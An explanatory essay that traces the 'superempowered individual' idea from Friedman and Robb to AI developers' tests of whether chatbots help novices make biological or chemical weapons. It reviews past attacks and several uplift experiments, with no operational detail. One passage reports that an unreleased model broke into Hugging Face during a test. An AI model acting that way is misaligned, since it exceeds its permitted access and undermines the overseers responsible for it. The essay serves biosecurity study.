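# The superempowered individual and what AI adds to the power of lone attackers

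## Friedman's and Robb's idea, and how it came to be applied to AI

A superempowered individual is someone who can use technology to affect states or whole societies without the backing of a government or large institution. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman popularized the term in a 1999 book about globalization, applying it to campaigners and financiers as well as terrorists. Security writers soon narrowed it to attackers and linked it to the broader claim of a "democratization of destruction", which holds that the means of mass harm are spreading from states to small groups and then to individuals. Since 2023, leading AI developers have tested their models for a version of this danger by checking whether a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon.

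### Three balances of power

In *The Lexus and the Olive Tree*, Friedman wanted to explain what had replaced the Cold War system, which he saw as built on nation-states alone, with two superpowers at its centre. He argues that globalization rests on three overlapping balances. The first is between states, with the United States now the only superpower. The second is between states and global markets, meaning the millions of investors who can help to topple a government by moving their money elsewhere. His example is the fall of Suharto in Indonesia. The third and newest balance is between states and individuals. Globalization had lowered many of the walls that limited people's movement and had wired the world into networks, so a single person could now act on the world stage "without the traditional mediation" of governments, companies or any other institution.

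Friedman gives three examples. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in Greenwich, Connecticut, built up financial bets larger than China's foreign reserves without the US government's knowledge. Osama bin Laden declared war on the United States, which fired cruise missiles at him as if he were a country. Jody Williams won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her part in the international ban on landmines, and called email her secret weapon.

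None of these people acted alone. Friedman himself writes that bin Laden had a "global network" and that Williams organized 1,000 human rights and arms control groups on six continents. The Nobel committee split her prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and the ban took effect because governments signed a treaty, in a process that Canada's government had launched. The hedge fund was a firm that traded largely on borrowed money, and when its bets failed in 1998, a group of banks had to rescue it. The examples support the weaker claim that the leader of a small organization or loose network could now get results that once took a state. That was a real change, but it doesn't show that one person with no institution behind them could do the same.

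The examples also have little in common beyond their reach. Williams persuaded people, the fund borrowed money and bin Laden ordered killings. These differences didn't trouble Friedman, since he counted both the "quite angry" and the "quite wonderful" as superempowered individuals, but most later writers used the term only for the angry ones.

### Robb's theory of cheap disruption

John Robb, a former US Air Force officer turned security consultant, built the idea into a theory of war in his 2007 book *Brave New War*. He had been watching the insurgency in Iraq and wanted to know why small, poor groups were doing so well against the strongest army in the world. In a 2010 interview with the website Boing Boing, he named the parts of his answer, which work together as follows.

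First, a small group can cheaply gain abilities it could never have developed for itself, through off-the-shelf technology, information from the internet and links to the world economy. Second, the group learns from strangers. Robb calls this open-source warfare, after the software that volunteers write and improve in public. One group tries a tactic, others see whether it worked, and the ones that copy it improve it, with no common command and often no common cause. In *Global Guerrillas* (2007), a review of the book in Small Wars Journal, the retired Marine Frank Hoffman picks out Robb's phrase for the result, a "global bazaar of violence". Third, the group chooses targets for their place in a network. A power grid or an oil pipeline has points on which much else depends, and a break at one of them spreads, so an attack that costs little can cause a huge loss. Hoffman adds that the attackers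 prefer partial disruption, which lets the costs accumulate without provoking an overwhelming response.

Robb's main example, which the reviewer Jim Henley quotes in *Open-source warfare*, is an attack on a pipeline in southern Iraq in the summer of 2004. It cost the attackers an estimated $2,000 and cost Iraq more than $50 million in lost oil exports. The quoted passage gives this as a return of 250,000 times the outlay, but $50 million divided by $2,000 is 25,000.

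His later figures deserve less trust. He told Boing Boing that militants in the Niger Delta cut Nigeria's oil output in 2007, which drove the world price to $147 a barrel, pushed American homeowners into default and helped bring on the financial panic of 2008. He puts the damage at tens of trillions of dollars. He gives no source for this, and he attributes the whole cost of the crisis to a loose alliance of Nigerian militants, although years of reckless lending had helped cause it.

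Robb based the forecast that made the book famous on cases like the Iraqi pipeline. He wrote that small groups could already wage war on states, and that the number of people required would keep falling as technology gave them more leverage. The end point, "perhaps in as little as 20 years", would be "the ability of one man to declare war on the world and win". Counting from 2007, that would be about 2027.

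This is a long extrapolation. The attackers in Robb's cases are groups, and his theory relies on many of them sharing methods. It is also unclear what winning would mean. In *New War and the Threat to Globalization*, Joyner (2007) suggested to Robb that neither Saddam Hussein's loyalists nor al-Qaeda had come any closer to their political aims. Robb replied that such groups gain autonomy and wealth, but that in an open-source insurgency they tend to cancel out each other's goals, so "nobody fully gets what they want". That explains how the weak can hurt the strong but not how they could win, and a lone man would seem worse placed than a militia to turn damage into anything he wanted.

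Joyner also asked why nobody had done this to the United States if it was so easy. Robb answered that the attacks of September 11 were hard for al-Qaeda to surpass, that the invasion of Afghanistan had hurt the organization, and that it had closer targets in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. These reasons are plausible for al-Qaeda, but they don't explain why no one else had tried, or had tried and succeeded.

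The best objection came from Glenn Reynolds, a sympathetic reader and law professor whose own book *An Army of Davids* had celebrated the power that technology gives to ordinary people. Reviewing Robb for City Journal, he pointed out that air forces had been trying to disrupt enemy systems for nearly a century and had always found it harder than they expected, because the other side reroutes and repairs. This directly affects Robb's arithmetic, since the loss from a broken pipeline is roughly the value of a day's flow multiplied by the number of days it takes to repair. A defender who halves the repair time therefore also halves the attacker's return.

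Reynolds still called the fragility of modern systems "acute", since firms had cut costs by holding little stock, sending most telephone traffic through a few trunk lines and doing without spare capacity. The 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America left 40 million Americans without power for hours or days, without any attacker. The recovery also lends some support to his first point. Robb's remedy was resilience, meaning local and decentralized systems that fail less badly, so the two men disagreed mainly about how much damage was likely.

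### Influence, disruption and mass killing

By this stage the phrase covered three different claims: that individuals are gaining influence, that they are gaining the power to disrupt, and that they are gaining the power to kill on a mass scale. Evidence for one does little to support the others. Influence depends on other people's consent, as Williams's did. Disruption depends on the target's own networks, and repairs limit the damage. Mass killing needs neither consent nor a fragile network, and deaths can't be reversed, but it requires a working weapon, which well-funded groups have failed to make.

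Reviewers almost immediately combined Robb's forecast that one person could defeat the world with claims about weapons of mass destruction. Reynolds follows the forecast directly with a line from Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* about research that could "put world-killer weapons in the hands of anyone having a bad hair day". But according to Henley, Robb thought chemical and biological weapons were not massively destructive, and nuclear weapons were much harder for small groups to get and use than most assessments supposed.

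The argument about killing began separately, with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy published in Wired in April 2000. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had stayed with states because they required rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, and knowledge alone would be enough to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The products might also copy themselves, so one release could do as much damage as an arsenal once did. Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" and wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

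Joy more or less assumed that a person could make a working weapon from written knowledge alone. If so, anything that spreads the knowledge spreads the weapon. But if the work also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that written instructions do not fully convey, then a library or a chatbot removes only some of the obstacles. Most of the later dispute about AI and biology is over this second possibility.

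The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most careful form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, he argues, cities would probably not have lasted long. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what is forbidden, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if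 doing so badly harmed them too.

The argument depends mostly on those few. Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each, independently, has a small chance *p* of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If, for illustration, *p* is one in a million and a thousand people are able, that chance is about 0.1 per cent. With a million people able, it is about 63 per cent, even though no one has become more malicious. On this view, it is more important to watch how many people have the ability than how angry they are.

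Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional, and he does not claim that a black ball exists. He also sets a high threshold for devastation, roughly the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. His possible remedies include surveillance of everyone on earth, which led some readers to examine his premises more closely. But together, Joy and Bostrom had shifted the discussion of superempowered individuals from attacks on pipelines, which Robb had described, to the misuse of laboratory science, and AI developers then took up that question.

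### How AI developers made it a test

Developers measure this risk as uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might soon help people make biological weapons, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company called this danger "novice uplift".

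OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating known threats. OpenAI defines novices as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person would otherwise have had, which OpenAI sets as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A new model can therefore meet the test even if it adds nothing to what a rival's chatbot already offers, because that chatbot did not exist in 2021.

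The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and to use them. It gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background, so both companies mean someone with some technical training. Both also set a much lower threshold for harm than Bostrom does. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe harm, while Bostrom's 15 per cent of humanity is more than a billion people.

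In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic reasoned that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of harm, which is Bostrom's *N*. The company also saw "no clear reason" to think that defences against these weapons would improve enough to make up for it, whereas Reynolds had argued that defenders of networks tend to catch up.

However, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a thousand novices tried, the first figure would mean a one-in-ten chance of a single success and the second would mean a thousand weapons. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is no more exact.

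In practice, the companies have acted before they could show that a model crossed the line. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include filters that block dangerous exchanges about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model passed the threshold. But after trials that compared people working with and without the model, it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology without "definitive evidence" of meaningful help. A High rating or an ASL-3 release often means that the company could not rule out the danger, so it is weak evidence that any novice could build a weapon.

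By 2026 such ratings were routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same biological rating for both GPT-6.2 models.

The thresholds for novices have changed less than the policies around them. Anthropic's old threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, while the July 2026 text covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations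 alone. OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach. In August the company announced changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described them as a rewrite, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that the company will "evolve" the framework. The reasons had little to do with novices. During a test, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking.

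Both companies treat new kinds of weapon separately, and their criteria for these mostly don't concern lone individuals. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, as revised in May 2026, describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, using a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical level for biology refers to an expert, but a model also meets it if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. Such a model would make the user's skill irrelevant, and this criterion is the closest either document comes to what Joy described.

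AI's hacking ability has also revived Robb's version of the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI warns that this level of capability could lead to catastrophe "from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems. Robb predicted something close to this, for around the same date. Reynolds's question about how fast the other side can make repairs also applies here.

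## What small groups and lone attackers achieved before AI chatbots

Robb's forecast and the AI companies' thresholds are both based on the idea that technology largely determines how much harm one person can do. Past attacks are a partial test of this idea and give it little support. The chemical and biological weapons that groups and individuals made have killed few people, while the deadliest attackers used guns, bombs, vehicles and, on September 11, airliners.

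### Sarin, anthrax, guns and trucks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had resources no lone attacker could match, including tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, late 1990s) gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) gives 14 deaths, including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of illness, and only 50 severe injuries. It also says that a better method of release could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps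 thousands, so the low toll was partly luck.

The cult tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but both attempts failed completely, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that only one other group or person outside a government is known to have tried to make and spread an aerosolized biological weapon.

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and sickening 17. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US Army, had acted alone. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reported that Ivins died in an apparent suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the finding. If it is right, Ivins was a lone actor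 but a poor example of a superempowered individual, because he had years of specialist training and took the anthrax from the government laboratory that employed him.

The biological attack that affected the most people was much cruder. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella, infecting 751 people and putting 45 in hospital. Nobody died, and the attackers had only wanted to make people temporarily ill.

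In June 2016 Omar Mateen, acting alone, shot 49 people dead at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida, nearly ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. No terrorist group had trained him, though he worked as an armed security guard and knew how to shoot. Vehicle attacks take even less skill. On New Year's Day 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, about as many as Aum killed in Tokyo.

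Even groups with armies had little success with chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers said that all the deaths were from the blasts rather than the gas. Its successor, the Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and at its height ruled more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but at lower concentrations than the armies of the First World War had produced.

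Plots to use the poison ricin have been even less successful, and three of them, in Britain, Germany and India, poisoned no one. An al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain tried to make ricin in 2003. An Islamic State supporter in Cologne produced some in 2018, but German police arrested him before he could use it. In 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor with links to Islamic State's Afghan branch who was carrying material for making ricin.

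A wider count than these famous cases shows that lone attackers do sometimes obtain unconventional weapons. START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, compiled at the University of Maryland, lists 593 events involving such weapons and attackers outside governments between 1990 and 2024. In the version that Righetti used, 263 of 581 attempts to obtain a weapon succeeded, or 45 per cent. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, and in 10 of the 48 that involved biological agents. Success here means only having the weapon. Righetti thinks even these rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are harder to observe.

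### Why so few attacks worked

One explanation for why Aum Shinrikyo did so much better with chemicals than with germs is tacit knowledge. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) investigated the difference in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on interviews with the cult's members, some of them on death row. At the launch, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that trained chemists can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Professionals have the same trouble. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with the scientists who first built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Even virologists who knew the system found the experiment slow and difficult to repeat.

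It is less clear how much of this knowledge can't be written down. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggested to the publication Transformer that some skills people call tacit may consist of many scattered pieces of information that nobody can hold in mind without years of experience. A language model could hold that information, but the hand movements would still take practice.

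Another explanation is that an attacker has to get many things right in a row, over months, and most people give up. Righetti estimates, from past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, that of those who spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8 per cent after a year. The one-year figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 30 per cent. He checked the pattern of dropping out against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Aum was unusual, since Bleek found that repeated failures did not deter the cult.

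Attackers also have easier options. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies the history of terrorism and technology, writes that violent groups and individuals are attracted to technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, useful for several purposes, mature, commercially available and customizable. A rented truck has nearly all of these traits, while a home-grown pathogen has very few. Nobody has tested the list against data, but it fits the cases well.

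A shortage of educated terrorists doesn't seem to be the reason. More than half of the 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005 had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees. Maryland Today reports on a study that found no evidence that education affects whether an extremist pursues chemical or biological weapons.

Perhaps very few people want to carry out such attacks. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, and hardly any of their holders have attacked anyone. If attacks are rare for lack of motive rather than lack of skill, a chatbot that supplies skill changes little. But skill still matters on Bostrom's argument, because the more people are able to attack, the more likely it is that one of them will want to.

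### The chain of steps

*Who Should We Fear More* (2020), by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, compares amateur biologists, disgruntled scientists and governments. It models an attack as a chain of steps, from intention to release, and the attacker must pass every one. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, meaning skill and resources. Weak actors outnumber powerful ones.

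The result depends heavily on the number of steps. Suppose a strong actor passes each step nine times in ten and a weak one once in ten. Over five steps, the strong actor succeeds 59 per cent of the time and the weak one 0.001 per cent, so weak actors would have to outnumber strong ones by about 59,000 to one to be an equal threat. With two steps, the ratio falls to 81 to one. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if a biological attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, but that weak actors can quickly become the greater threat as the number of steps falls. They also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success.

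An invented example shows what AI could do to such a chain. Ten people a year attempt an attack that has five independent steps. Four of the steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and the fifth, hands-on production, has a 1 per cent chance. Each attempt therefore has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 chance of success, or about 0.06 per cent, so ten attempts a year would produce one success every 160 years on average.

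| Invented case | Each of four easier steps | Hands-on production | Chance per attempt | One success in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 1% | 0.06% | 160 years |
| AI helps only with production | 50% | 10% | 0.63% | 16 years |
| AI helps only with the easier steps | 90% | 1% | 0.66% | 15 years |
| AI helps with all five | 90% | 10% | 6.6% | 18 months |

An AI that gave no help in the laboratory could therefore still make an attack about ten times as likely by improving planning and the other easier steps. But even if those four steps were certain to succeed, the 1 per cent chance of success in production would keep the average at one successful attack every ten years. Only help with production could make successes more frequent than that.

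The example oversimplifies in at least two ways. It keeps the number of people trying at ten, although more might try if success looked more likely. It also treats the steps as independent, which they are not really. Righetti points out that someone who succeeds at the laboratory work is probably unusually able or persistent, and so is more likely to manage the other steps. If two steps each stop 90 per cent of people, the chance of passing both is 1 per cent if the steps are independent, but 10 per cent if the same people pass each step. Multiplying averages can therefore understate lone attackers' chance of success.

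Montague (2023), by contrast, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that for engineered organisms capable of a global catastrophe, one step is so much harder than the rest that poorly resourced actors will fail at it, and that advances in biotechnology and AI don't make it easier. His claim is about new organisms, so it is less reassuring about known diseases. Nelson still worries about stronger actors. In a 2026 Time article, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complained that AI safety work is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects groups and states.

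### Whether the pattern will last

There have been too few past attacks to estimate small probabilities well. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. None of the 48 lone attempts in Righetti's count ended in mass death, but by a standard statistical calculation, 48 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. In the invented example, a success rate of 0.06 per cent means one catastrophe in 160 years and a rate of 0.66 per cent means one in 15, yet 48 straight failures would be unsurprising at either rate. The average past attack is also a poor guide to the worst one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes most terrorist attacks as killing few people, with a few extreme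 outliers.

The other problem is that these cases are old. Nearly all of the attackers worked without chatbots, so their failures show how hard the task was with only books, colleagues and the internet.

Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst at the think tank New America, reviewed much of this history in September 2026. He finds that terrorists could not overcome the barriers to true weapons of mass destruction, and that exaggerated fears of such weapons helped bring about the invasion of Iraq. Yet he concludes that AI and synthetic biology may end this pattern, and that terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. One of his reasons is that the warnings now come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians.

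Specialists have raised false alarms too, so that reason is weak. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which disputes the idea that amateur biology would arm terrorists, quotes a similar prediction from 2008, of a world where "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms in a garage.

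Bergen's technical evidence is better, but most of it concerns design. Stanford scientists used AI to design 16 new viruses that can kill bacteria and are harmless to people. In 2022 a drug-discovery company found that its software could propose thousands of toxic compounds within hours, though Cronin objected that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that they would work. Bergen says that creating new viruses is still highly complex and requires special laboratories. Better design makes some steps easier, but his case for lone attackers depends on AI also helping with the hands-on work. Researchers have begun to measure that help in wet labs.

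## Experiments on how much AI helps people with dangerous biology

In early 2024, OpenAI and the American think tank RAND each published a trial in which people worked on plans for a biological attack with or without a chatbot. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from AI, meaning one that chance could not easily explain. The trials used models from 2023, which developers have long since surpassed. Both involved only written tasks, so they could not show whether AI helps with the hands-on work.

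### Eight weeks in a wet lab

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested how much AI helps novices with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The 76 in the control group had only the internet.

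Participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

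Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without.

| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine completions are too few to settle much. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial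 had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from about 7 to 12 per cent. The trial does rule out a rise to the 40 per cent they had planned for, since by a standard calculation the true success rate with AI was probably no higher than about 13 per cent.

The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A novice with a 20 per cent chance of success using the internet would have about a 28 per cent chance with AI, but the true figure could be as low as 15 per cent or as high as 52. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they had not planned the analysis in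 advance.

The 1.4-fold gain also applies to only one task. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same model's estimate is only 1.32-fold, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas three separate gains of 1.4 would multiply to almost threefold. The combined gain is presumably smaller because AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA, and because the most able people tend to pass every task with or without help.

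AI users got further in some ways. On average, they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the control group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of AI users managed this task against 63 per cent of the control group, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers split the four main tasks into 22 stages, AI users had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through. But AI seems to have helped people get past the first obstacles, and an attacker who does that has more chances to succeed later.

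AI helped most clearly with growing cells, a task that depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, though more than half the novices managed it without AI. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers on this task. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no better at requesting the right ones. These results don't fit a simple account in which AI supplies knowledge and tacit skill remains the obstacle. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that novices learn some techniques best by watching.

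A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had broadly similar results. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and tests confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. With only five people in each group, one person's luck can also change the result. In early sessions with a version that had vision and speech, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

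### What forecasters had expected

The Active Site result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 per cent.

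The virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 per cent success without AI and 40 per cent with it. Their main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many novices could do the work at all. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, which happens to match the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate.

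The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of AI users succeeded, against 5 per cent of the control group, they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent. So most of them regard novices' laboratory skill as only part of the danger.

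By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. This gave some reason to expect more from AI, but it was unclear whether a novice could make use of the model's answers.

### Better answers on a screen

Novices can use AI's help, at least in part, on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with AI or without.

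AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. The headline figure of 4.16 times, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On questions about human pathogens, the novices scored 41 per cent and the experts 31 per cent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may not show the best they could do.

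The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, compared with 33 per cent for experts and 25 per cent for novices with AI. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI beat every model. But a few participants had found that test's questions online, so the result is weak evidence that the novices added anything.

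This result and Active Site's can both be true. A written test only requires an answer, whereas someone in a laboratory also has to act on it, notice what has gone wrong and try again. In the computer study, novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong, and a beginner often can't tell which ones. Such errors matter more in a procedure, where one bad choice of material can ruin weeks of work, than on a test, where each question stands alone.

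Time probably matters too. Active Site's control group had eight weeks to find the right web page or video, which gave them a chance to catch up with people who could ask an AI. One of the computer tasks supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper for a long virology problem, and the advantage of AI disappeared. People with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it scored 58. This was only one task, though, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of its instructions.

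The findings may also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Active Site trial could easily have missed a real doubling of success in the laboratory, so although the practical gain is probably smaller than the large gain on written problems, nobody has measured it well.

### Novices writing plans

Planning an attack is harder than answering a test question, because the parts of a plan have to work together. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise of this kind for Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The 527 participants had some basic education in the relevant science, except in the nuclear part, which required none. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, using an unreleased model or an ordinary search engine. In the biological scenario, they played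 a lone attacker with $7,500. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

The researchers found no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans met their standard, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely. To meet this strict standard, AI had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on some measure of quality, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. AI could have had some effect without meeting it. The experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6 per cent, but they were judging written plans that nobody carried out.

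Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users produced plans that scored zero. Yet Beam, tested alone, had scored 52 per cent on written virology questions where experts averaged 21.

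Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no control group using only the internet. It does compare the two models, which suits the company's purpose of learning whether Beam adds to the danger from models that people can already download.

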